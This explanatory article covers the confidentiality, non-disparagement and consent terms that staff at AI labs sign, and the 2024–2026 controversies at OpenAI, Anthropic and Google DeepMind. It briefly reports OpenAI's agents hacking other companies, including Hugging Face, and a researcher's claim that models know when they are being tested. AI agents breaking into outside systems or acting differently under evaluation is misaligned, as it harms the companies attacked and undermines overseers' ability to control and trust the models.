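# Non-disclosure agreements and informed consent for staff in high-risk AI research

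## What do staff at an AI lab agree to when they sign?

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids the person who signs it to share information the other party treats as confidential. NDAs are common across the technology industry, including at the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The secrets at these companies can concern public safety as well as profit. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes a summer in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into other companies, and executives at some leading AI companies joined calls for ways to avert disaster. The people who build these systems have usually signed an NDA, and they are often the only ones able to recognise such a danger early, as *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*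 (2025), by the lawyers Bullock and Arnold, points out.

The agreements that AI lab staff sign became a public controversy in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to accept lasting limits on what they could say or lose equity they had already earned. Contract and employment law determine which of these promises are legally binding. Research ethics applies a stricter standard, informed consent, which requires that the signer knew the relevant facts, understood them and was free to refuse.

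### From the job application to the last day

Staff agree to terms in stages rather than in a single secrecy contract, and at OpenAI the first stage comes before any job offer. Anyone who submits a job application accepts OpenAI's *Arbitration Agreement*, which sends later disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. Applicants also give up the right to bring claims as a group. If OpenAI hires the applicant, the same agreement covers the whole employment, including claims about trade secrets, whistleblowing and retaliation (punishment for raising a concern), but it exempts reports to government agencies. Either side may still ask a court for a quick injunction to enforce an agreement meant to prevent irreparable harm. This exception probably helps an employer trying to stop a leak more than an employee contesting a dismissal.

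The offer letter comes next. It sets out the post and the pay, and usually makes the job conditional on signing other documents, above all a confidentiality and invention agreement. xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, requires every employee to sign one, and its *Complaint* (2025) in a lawsuit against a former engineer, Xuechen Li, quotes the form at length. The form defines confidential information to include trade secrets, code, data, ideas and know-how, as well as anything else non-public that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. The employee promises to keep all of this secret during and after the job. In the passages xAI quotes, the only exceptions are disclosures that the work requires or that a company officer expressly authorises. The employee also agrees in advance that any breach would cause "immediate and irreparable injury", which makes it easier for xAI to get an injunction.

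The invention part of such an agreement gives the company ownership of whatever the employee devises for it. xAI also counts those inventions as confidential information, so its engineers may not disclose even their own ideas from the job. Li signed on 26 February 2024, which xAI says was about the day he began work.

Some projects carry additional secrecy rules. OpenAI runs its most sensitive work under a system called "tenting", which limits information about a project to people the company has read into it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the system walls off even senior staff from one another. A former engineer quoted in Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* describes internal chat workspaces with layered permissions. None of these accounts of access rules mentions a new contract. The rules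 still change what the original promise amounts to, because new hires agree to protect secrets before anyone can tell them what the secrets are about, and each project adds more.

Equity papers are mostly pay documents, and the sums can be very large. xAI says it arranged for Li to sell about $7 million of company stock in the summer of 2025. At Anthropic, outstanding stock options had an intrinsic value of $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Intrinsic value is the estimated worth of the shares minus the price holders must pay for them. About half of the total belonged to options that had already vested, meaning the holders had earned them.

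At OpenAI, the equity agreements also indirectly affected what staff could say. Staff held units in a separate company under "unit grant agreements". The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave a departing employee cite section 4 of those agreements, which required anyone with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them. Employees might therefore have agreed to this important exit condition years earlier, in a document about pay.

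That release is an example of an exit agreement, the contract that a company offers to someone who is leaving. It lapsed if the employee did not sign within seven days. The employee gave up legal claims, renewed the duty of confidentiality and promised not to disparage the company, and OpenAI could take the units back if it proved a breach. OpenAI has since apologised and promised to remove the offending provisions. xAI's exit document is simpler. Departing employees certify that they have searched for and returned all company documents, and they agree to let xAI inspect personal systems to confirm that they have deleted what they should. The agreement from their first day already obliges them to sign this document if xAI requires it.

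### Secrecy and criticism

OpenAI's release imposed two duties that people often confuse. Paragraph 12 covered confidentiality, and paragraph 14 contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism even when it rests only on public facts. Suppose a former employee tells a journalist, "They released that model too early, and their own published safety report shows it." The remark reveals no confidential information, so it does not breach an NDA. It does breach a non-disparagement clause, because it disparages the company in a way likely to hurt its reputation.

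A document's title is a poor guide to the duties it contains. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, a researcher who left Google DeepMind in October 2026 posted a clause barring criticism for life, which came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. Anthropic's published *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026) has no non-disparagement clause, and its definition of confidential information excludes anything that becomes public through no fault of the contractor.

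A broad enough NDA can prevent much of the same criticism as a non-disparagement clause. OpenAI's paragraph 12 listed policies, staffing, practices and even "philosophies" as proprietary information, and barred disclosure of "anything relating to" such information. Someone who has spent years at a company will find it hard to prove that their criticism of it is not based at all on what they saw there.

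### Contractors, data workers and outside testers

Both employees and contractors sign confidentiality agreements. Under Anthropic's contractor terms, the duty of secrecy expires after five years unless the parties renew it, whereas xAI's employees accept one that continues after they leave. Anthropic's contractors also agree not to do similar work for another frontier AI company, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and xAI, for up to six months after the contract ends.

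Data workers write, rate and transcribe the material that models learn from, and they may see things that few engineers do. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI faced internal controversy over 'Project Rabbit'* reports that xAI had employees transcribe sexually explicit conversations between users and its chatbot. So some of the paperwork for data workers deals with matters other than secrecy.

Outside testers see less of a company than its staff do, though they sometimes see part of it in depth. After OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face, OpenAI let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, examine internal records of the incident. The company and the outside organisation normally agree on confidentiality terms for such access.

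It also leaves the company's own staff unsure how freely they may talk to the visitors. OpenAI fired three safety employees in the autumn of 2026 and said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. All three dispute this. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He also wrote that he had never shared its intellectual property. KJZZ's account does not establish who is right. Either way, a company can punish staff for talking by firing them under an internal policy, without suing them for breach of contract.

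### Why employers want secrecy

The most familiar reason for NDAs is commercial. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A company that let its staff talk freely could therefore lose legal protection for its secrets altogether, which largely explains why NDAs are so common. xAI counts model weights, training data, tuning methods and system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) among its trade secrets.

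In its case against Li, xAI alleges that he copied company files to personal storage on the day he received the proceeds of his second share sale, resigned three days later having already accepted a job at OpenAI, and then signed the exit certificate stating that he had returned everything. xAI asked a federal court to stop him from breaching the agreement of February 2024, and the court agreed, with modifications, in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed a separate suit against OpenAI for the second time in June 2026, reasoning that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. A company that struggles to recover anything from the rival that hires its staff has more reason to hold the staff themselves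 to a written promise.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, warns that a law protecting every disclosure by staff would let companies obtain one another's weights and algorithms by poaching a few well-placed employees. Reports of OpenAI's tighter security also point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose January 2025 model allegedly drew on data from ChatGPT. This is a weaker reason to bind staff to secrecy, because the alleged technique, distillation, trains one model on another's answers and needs no insider.

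LawAI accepts that publishing information about a model's dangerous capabilities could help criminals or foreign powers reproduce them. The public therefore has as much interest as the company in keeping those technical details secret. Users who confide in a chatbot also have good reason to want the workers who transcribe their conversations to keep them confidential. Government customers bring secrecy rules of their own. Google, for example, has a classified AI contract with the Pentagon.

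All of these are reasons to keep particular information confidential, but they don't support a ban on criticism based on public facts, which protects the company's reputation. Nor do they justify the broadest definitions of confidential information. xAI's catch-all, for example, would cover an internal test showing that a model is unsafe as well as the model's weights, because the test result is non-public and a competitor could use it.

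### Consent, and consent to what

The usual account of informed consent comes from *The Belmont Report*, an American statement of ethics for research on human subjects. Its three elements are information, comprehension and voluntariness. In the passage reproduced in Hawaii Pacific University's *Informed Consent*, information covers the procedures, their purposes, the risks and expected benefits, any alternatives, and an offer to answer questions and to let the person withdraw at any time. Comprehension means the person understands this information. Voluntariness means they agree without coercion or undue pressure.

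Contract law requires less than informed consent does. In the United States, as LawAI explains, competent adults may usually sign away any right unless the contract violates important public policy. The labs' documents reflect that lower standard and mostly rely on written statements that signers have understood the terms or are responsible for doing so. OpenAI tells applicants that reading and understanding the arbitration agreement is their "sole responsibility". Anthropic's contractors certify that they have carefully read and understood every provision, although the published text also binds them to a vendor code of conduct and has only the words "link to be added" where the link to that code should be. Companies can check understanding, as xAI does when it requires employees with access to sensitive data to complete training and then an assessment to show that they understood it.

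Whether consent is voluntary is harder to judge from a document, but giving people seven days to sign or lose equity they have earned is pressure. Staff also have no real equivalent of a research subject's right to withdraw from a study, because an employee who leaves xAI is still bound to silence.

How much any of this matters depends on what the person is consenting to. Most of the agreements described so far are promises to keep silent. Part of the harm from such a promise falls on people who never signed it, those a warning would have reached. Informing the signer, however carefully, does not make up for the fact that these people had no say in it.

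Agreeing to risky work is different from agreeing to secrecy. The Independent reported that xAI asked some employees to sign a waiver accepting that they would handle violent, sexual or otherwise offensive material that might be "disturbing, traumatizing" or cause them "psychological stress". The signer bears the harm, much as in a dangerous trade, so the natural question is whether the worker knew enough about the hazard and could refuse the work.

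Staff may also agree to be studied, or to serve as a source of data. xAI recorded workers talking with colleagues for 15 to 30 minutes to gather training material. Futurism's *Grok's New Face* reports that one worker asked whether the company could make their face say things they had never said, and that the consent form limited use of the recordings to training and ruled out "a digital version of you". This comes closest to the situation the Belmont Report addresses, because others gather data about the worker, who is in effect a research subject. Yet xAI required staff to sign the form, which is hard to reconcile with voluntary consent.

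The same worker can face all of these in one job, and agreeing to one does not mean agreeing to another. Someone who signs a waiver about traumatic material accepts a risk to their own health, but does not agree to keep quiet about what the work did to them. Any such duty would come from a separate document.

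## What have AI companies' agreements forbidden staff to say?

AI companies rarely publish the agreements that bind their staff. Most of what outsiders know about the wording comes from people who fell out with a company or leaked its documents, so the record is uneven. It is most complete for OpenAI, because the journalist Kelsey Piper obtained the company's exit documents and published them at Vox in May 2024.

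### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI was asking departing staff to give up the right to criticise it by 2017 at the latest, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers. The company then had little leverage over anyone who refused. A former employee who worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, commented under the post that they had no equity, so the exit agreement could not threaten to take it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said in a leaked message to staff, quoted by the blogger Hasnain, that the provision threatening equity dated from 2019.

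A separation letter signed by Kwon and seen by Vox told departing OpenAI staff to sign a release of claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units, but the release itself expired after seven days. At least two employees asked for more time and OpenAI resisted, according to Business Insider's account of the Vox report. Seven days is not long to get legal advice on a contract when the equity at stake may be worth millions of dollars.

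The term "release of claims" normally means a promise not to sue, so it gave little warning of a ban on criticism. The ban was lifelong and covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Another clause required the employee to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper as writing that merely acknowledging the agreement would violate it.

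Anyone who broke these promises became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. They could also lose all their vested equity, as could anyone who declined to sign, according to the part of Piper's report that the programmer Simon Willison excerpted. Less conspicuously, OpenAI could leave the units in a former employee's name but block their sale. Staff could sell only when an opportunity came up, and one former employee wrote that OpenAI had not let them donate their units or give them to a colleague. Units that can't be sold or given away are worth very little in practice.

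People disagree about how much the release covered beyond criticism. Scholl and his co-authors read it as a ban on any act that might damage OpenAI's finances, which could include supporting a regulation that cost the company money. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the relevant clause only stopped former staff from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. The wording supports Hilton's reading, since it forbids the employee to "interfere with OpenAI's relationship" with its staff, suppliers, vendors or investors, and someone who testifies in favour of a safety law does not obviously do that. But the next sentence of the release bans disparagement, and Hilton's point does not apply to that ban.

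Because the secrecy clause barred signers from mentioning the agreement, outsiders could easily take their silence to mean that they had nothing critical to say. Many people still working at OpenAI did not know that they would face the agreement when they left. Scholl and his co-authors compiled an incomplete list of former staff and estimated that more than 500 people may have signed. That figure is a rough guess based on who had left, since nobody outside the company could check who had signed. They removed three people from the list after those people reported that they had never signed.

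Some of those still on the list had moved to government AI safety institutes or to organisations that evaluate models, where they may need to judge OpenAI frankly. One commenter doubted that this mattered much, because people in such posts usually avoid criticising single companies in public anyway. Another replied that when events do force such a person to speak, an undisclosed personal reason to stay quiet is a serious problem. This seems right even if the person never consciously considers the contract, because the public cannot allow for a conflict of interest it doesn't know about.

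As a remedy, Scholl and his co-authors asked former OpenAI staff who were free of the agreement to announce it. Each announcement would make the silence of the others a little more informative. They borrowed the idea from telecommunications, where some companies post a "warrant canary", a statement that they have never received a secret government order for customer data, and take it down if one arrives.

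### Kokotajlo's refusal and the release of former staff

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024 without signing the release. On 11 May he confirmed on LessWrong that the equity he gave up had made up about 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reports in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* that news outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company in future and was not yet sure what he would want to say. Any lifelong clause of this kind poses the same difficulty, because it covers criticisms the signer has not yet thought of, about conduct that may not have happened yet.

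Piper published her first report on 17 May and later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so even if people refused to sign. He called the episode embarrassing and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Four days later Vox published more documents, some signed by Altman and Kwon. Gizmodo took them as a sign that Altman had known after all. He had signed terms that used former staff's equity as leverage against them, though he may not have read them closely. Kwon's leaked message is more awkward for the company. He wrote that the team had caught the provision about a month earlier, so somebody at OpenAI probably knew of the problem before the press did.

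On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it was releasing "a majority" of them from non-disparagement. AIWI describes an exception for agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that OpenAI also removed the wording from its standard exit contract. A spokesperson apologised for not changing the language sooner and told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, that it "doesn't reflect our values or the company we want to be".

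OpenAI told some former staff by email that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". It released others, but only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms (non-solicitation usually means not recruiting former colleagues). A release ends the duty, whereas a company that only says it does not intend to enforce a term can later change its mind. One former employee, who by then worked with METR, pointed out that the agreement allowed changes only in a writing signed by both parties, so it was unclear what an email from one side achieved.

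The narrower emails also left the secrecy clause in force. The former employee from 2017 wanted to announce the release, but saying "OpenAI released me" would disclose an agreement they had promised never to mention. They asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission and got it. Others may not have asked. Only five people had publicly reported a release when Scholl and his co-authors counted, and this problem could explain part of the gap between five and "a majority".

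Even staff fully released from the disparagement clause were less free to speak than it might appear. Kokotajlo, who had signed nothing on leaving, noted that he was "still under confidentiality obligations" from when he joined. The former employee at METR thought that confidentiality agreements suppressed criticism more than the disparagement clause did. They also named informal pressures, such as a lab becoming less keen to collaborate or making life harder for the critic's colleagues. They had signed the release not imagining that it covered reasonable, factual criticism, or that OpenAI could take back their equity. This is one person's account, but they had no obvious reason to play down the release's effect.

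### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the agreements. The SEC regulates securities markets and pays people whose tips lead to large penalties. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including through a confidentiality agreement. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the whistleblowers' letter to Reuters, and Shah's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* describes the allegations.

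The letter's most general allegation was that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements were so restrictive that workers could face penalties for raising concerns with federal authorities. OpenAI allegedly made staff waive their federal right to whistleblower compensation, which would remove the financial incentive to risk reporting. It also allegedly required them to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal regulators. Such a rule can deter reporting even if the company never refuses, because employees have to reveal that they plan to report. The non-disparagement clauses allegedly made no exemption for telling the SEC about securities violations, so a report to the agency could itself count as disparagement.

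The whistleblowers asked the SEC to open an investigation right away and fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. They also wanted it to make OpenAI hand over every contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, including those with investors, and to review any steps the company was taking to fix the problem. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. The SEC said it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists.

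AIWI found no public sign that the SEC had acted, but this is weak evidence either way because the agency is habitually silent, and the allegations remain unproven. In July, five US senators wrote to Altman, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any provisions that could penalise employees who raise concerns. In August, Grassley asked him for details of any SEC investigation and for the number of employees who had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities. A few requests would show that staff took the consent rule seriously, while none might mean either that they ignored it or that it had discouraged them from reporting.

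### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic's use of non-disparagement terms also came out through public pressure, after people on LessWrong alleged that the company had paid at least one departing employee to promise silence and keep the promise secret. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied there, acknowledging that the company had by default included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June because using them routinely conflicted with its mission.

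McCandlish stressed that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity. This difference is important because severance pay, which companies usually offer to people they dismiss or lay off, is money the employee has not yet earned. Someone who values the freedom to criticise can turn it down and be no worse off than before. A startup founder in the discussion said that both severance templates they had received, one from an investor and one from a law firm, banned disparagement and required the terms to be kept confidential. Anthropic's terms may therefore have been ordinary, which is some defence of the company's motives but little comfort to the public if ordinary severance terms keep people quiet about dangerous technology.

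Anthropic's McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". A former employee replied that theirs had clearly prohibited any discussion of its existence or terms. Anthropic later released that person from the agreement. McCandlish then explained that the company did not deny having offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and that everyone was now free to mention theirs.

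McCandlish promised that Anthropic would not use an old agreement against someone raising concerns about its safety. Read literally, the promise does not cover criticism on other subjects, such as how the company treats its staff or which customers it accepts. He also wrote that Anthropic would keep honouring its existing obligations, for example under mutual agreements. A former employee whose complaint mixes safety with other matters would still need to ask for an individual release to be sure they could speak freely.

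Outsiders know less about most other developers. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades AI companies partly on whether they have made clear that their agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. In the January 2026 edition, AIWI reports, Anthropic received 10 out of 10 for an explicit statement to that effect. OpenAI and Google received 7, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received 0 because they had not publicly disclosed any such protection. The scores depend on what companies choose to publish. A zero therefore does not prove that a company gags its staff, and Google received its 7 nine months before the public learned what some of its British contracts contained.

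### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

In April 2026 Google announced a contract that let the Pentagon use its AI models in classified settings, and several researchers left over the following months. One was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through electrical grids. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people. She stopped work the day after the announcement, using sick leave and holiday, and her last day was 20 October.

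On 21 October the BBC published an interview in which Liguori said that her contract required secrecy and, in principle, also barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. On the same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month, posted on X the clause from his 2024 confidentiality agreement. It "forbids any criticism forever", he wrote, and it had no exception for protected disclosures, which are reports that an employer cannot legally punish a worker for making. He had formally raised the matter inside the company in September, by his account without result.

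Liguori's interview led current staff in Britain to check their own contracts. Some found the same clause, which suggests they had signed it without noticing or had since forgotten it. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, writes that many had accepted the clause as a condition of employment. The clause differs most from OpenAI's release in its timing. OpenAI put its clause to departing staff, who at least knew what they might want to criticise, whereas Google put its clause to new hires, who had not yet seen the work and could refuse only by turning down the job.

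Dozens of employees joined a discussion of the clause on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. The Washington Post reviewed a contract and interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared action from the company. One argued that the public deserves to know about a technology that is changing this fast, and that "often this is the only way that people find out about the harms", as quoted by NDTV. Another doubted that the clause would stand up in court, but thought that if it wouldn't, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". British law voids such terms where they would block certain public-interest disclosures, but employees who aren't sure which disclosures qualify may still keep quiet.

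On Friday 30 October a Google executive told staff internally that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson announced a change to the terms for new hires, which included "removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". IBTimes UK points out that existing contracts are unchanged, and that the change frees new hires only from the restriction on what they say after they leave.

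This leaves three groups in different positions. New hires may not disparage Google while they work there, but may do so afterwards. Existing staff have signed a lifelong ban, but an executive has assured them that Google will not enforce it after they leave. People who had already left, such as Kirsch, appear to have the same assurance. The assurance to existing staff came in an internal message, much like OpenAI's "does not intend to enforce" emails. Employees have asked Google to amend the contracts, and the company has not said whether it will. Its reasons for keeping the lifelong ban in older contracts are hard to guess, since it has dropped the ban for new hires. Amending thousands of contracts would be tedious, but Google could release everyone with a single signed letter.

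Despite this, Liguori and Kirsch both spoke publicly, though carefully. Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026) reports that Liguori published her resignation letter on her own site with a note that she spoke in a personal capacity and not for Google. She resigned over the Pentagon deal and Project Nimbus, a cloud contract that Google and Amazon have with the Israeli government, both of which the press had already covered. She also said of working there, "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak." According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, Google answered that it has dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Kirsch criticised the company's oversight of military uses and told the BBC that Google "seems to have no right to control or veto" what the Pentagon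 does with its AI.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned in June, wrote in a July blog post that senior management had insisted, before Google signed a deal of this kind, that it would not do so, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. What managers tell their staff is not usually public, so a broad confidentiality agreement, read strictly, might well cover this statement, although it reveals nothing about how Google's models work and would be of little use to a competitor.

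### Data labellers and content moderators

The people who label training data and remove disturbing material from platforms have much less bargaining power than researchers, and their agreements seem to restrict more of their lives. Most work for outsourcing firms rather than for the AI companies themselves, often in countries with weak labour protections. Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee (2025), who do research with the labour rights organisation Equidem, describe agreements that bar workers from talking about their jobs even to relatives or therapists in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence*. Onyango, a young Kenyan data labeller who worked on subcontracts for Meta and OpenAI, told Equidem that he could share nothing with his family. "I have kept everything bottled inside of me," he said.

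Equidem approached workers in Kenya, Colombia, Ghana and the Philippines for interviews. In Colombia 75 of the 105 people it contacted declined (about 71%), as did 68 of 110 in Kenya (about 62%). Organisers and union leaders told the researchers that NDAs were the reason. This is plausible, and a former labeller in Colombia said that people there will not even speak the word "NDA". But the explanation is second-hand, since the people who refused did not give their own reasons. Some may have been afraid of losing their jobs whatever they had signed, or may not have wanted to relive the work for a stranger.

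The published account also quotes workers and organisers rather than the contracts, so it is hard to tell how far the contracts forbid these conversations and how far workers only fear that they do. An NDA that covers "all information relating to the work" could keep a worker as silent as one that explicitly forbids talking to therapists, if the worker cannot risk finding out which disclosures the company would pursue. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, said that many workers come to it "shaking, terrified by what they've signed".

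The harm from this silence is partly medical. Moderators may review up to 1,000 videos in a shift, some showing murder, rape or the abuse of children. Equidem documented more than 60 cases of severe psychological harm, including depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, and another 76 workers described physical symptoms such as panic attacks and chronic fatigue. Because these figures cover only workers willing to talk, they don't show how common such harm is, and they probably leave out the people most frightened by the NDAs. An AI lab's secrets are at least valuable to its competitors, but it is difficult to see what commercial interest a company has in stopping a moderator from telling a therapist, who is already required to keep it confidential, what the job has done to them.

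### What the people who left in 2026 have said

The best-known resignation of 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI systems that improve themselves. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had more than 115 million views.

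Coxon disclosed very little that was secret. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejects the label of whistleblower because he thinks he was saying in public what AI researchers say to each other in private. He also did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarizes his complaint as being that this work is inadequate given the pressure the companies are under. Asked about Anthropic, he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he worried about what it would do later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

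Coxon did say some things that he could have learned only by working there, or at least could say with more authority because he had. He told Axios that models know when researchers are testing them, and that this is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also described a mood at work of "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which people could use to justify pressing on. Neither remark reveals a technique, but a definition of confidential information as broad as the one in OpenAI's 2024 exit papers might make even a remark about the mood in the office a breach. Nobody appears to have treated it as a breach, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

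Coxon gave no example of a particular model, test or decision that had gone wrong. That could be because his contracts forbade it, or because he had seen nothing of the kind, as his answer about Anthropic suggests. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether his warning is speculation, as critics can claim, or whether he knows worse than he says, as supporters can assume. Liguori and Kirsch had an easier task because they objected to contracts that the public already knew about, so they could make their full case without revealing anything confidential.

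Coxon's equity complicates the comparison with Kokotajlo. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and said that he no longer had anything to gain by raising the company's value. But he kept his OpenAI equity and has not disclosed how much it is. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when the political scientist Robert Reich asked him at Stanford in November why he would not give it up, Coxon replied, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money". He also said he was not sure he had been right to leave, since he might have done more good by staying and working on safety. Under the exit papers that OpenAI used until May 2024, a former employee who publicly called the company irresponsible would have risked losing their equity.

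## What can a confidentiality agreement lawfully forbid?

Most of the restrictions in a typical confidentiality agreement are lawful. Courts in the United States and Britain start from freedom of contract, the principle that adults may bind themselves to whatever terms they accept, and they treat a signature as acceptance whether or not the signer read the terms. In the English case *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed a form to buy a cigarette vending machine, and its small print excluded all warranties. The machine soon jammed, but she lost her case because she had signed the form and nobody had misled her about it. The court considered it irrelevant that she had not read it. American courts call this principle the duty to read.

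The staff who discovered only this autumn that their Google DeepMind contracts contain a lifetime ban on criticism cannot escape it by saying they didn't know about it. They would have to show that the company obtained their signatures improperly, or that a particular law limits what the clause can do.

### When a signature is not enough

An agreement does not bind someone who signed it under duress, meaning a wrongful threat that left them no reasonable alternative. Refusing to hire a person who won't sign is not wrongful, because the company has no duty to hire them. Threatening to take back shares that someone has already earned is closer to duress, and OpenAI made roughly that threat in its 2024 exit papers. But the company could have argued that its staff had accepted the condition years earlier, in their unit grant agreements. OpenAI dropped the terms before any court ruled on these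 arguments.

California courts may also refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, meaning one that is unfair both in how the parties made it and in what it contains. Under the state supreme court's decision in *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), more of one kind of unfairness can make up for less of the other, but both must be present. Standard employment agreements are nearly always somewhat unfair in how they are made, because applicants can't negotiate them, so disputes are usually about the terms. A promise to keep source code secret is ordinary, but a lifelong ban on criticism that binds only the employee, with unlimited damages for breach, would be much easier to attack. English judges have no equally general power to strike down a harsh bargain, and staff in Britain depend more on statutes.

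Public policy is the third ground. LawAI notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce NDAs against legitimate whistleblowers, but that an NDA can still be a powerful deterrent when the signer can't be sure what a court would do. This uncertainty favours the employer, because a company that drafts too broadly usually risks only that a judge will decline to enforce the excess, while an employee who guesses wrong may owe damages. LawAI adds that even companies with no wish to silence whistleblowers may adopt very broad NDAs to be safe.

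Some laws require more than a signature, but nearly all of them cover agreements signed on leaving a job. Under the US Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990, an employee aged 40 or over who signs away federal age-discrimination claims must have at least 21 days to consider the offer, or 45 in a group lay-off, and seven days after signing to change their mind. The employer must write the waiver in language the employee can understand, advise them in writing to consult a lawyer, and pay them something beyond what it already owes. Dolores Oubre, who worked at a power plant in Louisiana, got 14 days and no chance to revoke. She kept the severance money and sued, and in *Oubre v. Entergy* (1998) the Supreme Court let her claim go ahead. A seven-day deadline like the one in OpenAI's exit papers would also invalidate a 45-year-old's waiver of age claims, but not necessarily the ban on criticism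 in the same papers.

California has a shorter waiting period for separation agreements in general. An employer must tell the departing employee that they may consult a lawyer and give them a reasonable time to do so, of at least five business days. OpenAI's seven calendar days would normally include five business days, so its deadline may have met the minimum, although a judge could still ask whether a week was reasonable for a contract worth millions.

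In Britain, most waivers of statutory employment claims are valid only if the employee has had independent legal advice. Employers usually meet this condition through a settlement agreement, a written deal in which the worker gives up claims in return for money. Mondaq's *Government Consultation On The Misuse Of NDAs* (2026) notes that British NDAs most often appear in these agreements. The adviser has to explain how the deal affects the worker's right to go to a tribunal, which is much closer to informed consent than having the signer tick a box to say they have read everything.

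None of these rules covers the documents people sign when they join. xAI's lifelong secrecy duties come from forms signed on the first day, and Kirsch's ban on criticism came from a confidentiality agreement rather than a settlement, so neither document triggered a requirement for advice or time to consider. LawAI says that hardly anyone seriously considers quitting while filling out hiring paperwork.

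### What American law puts out of reach

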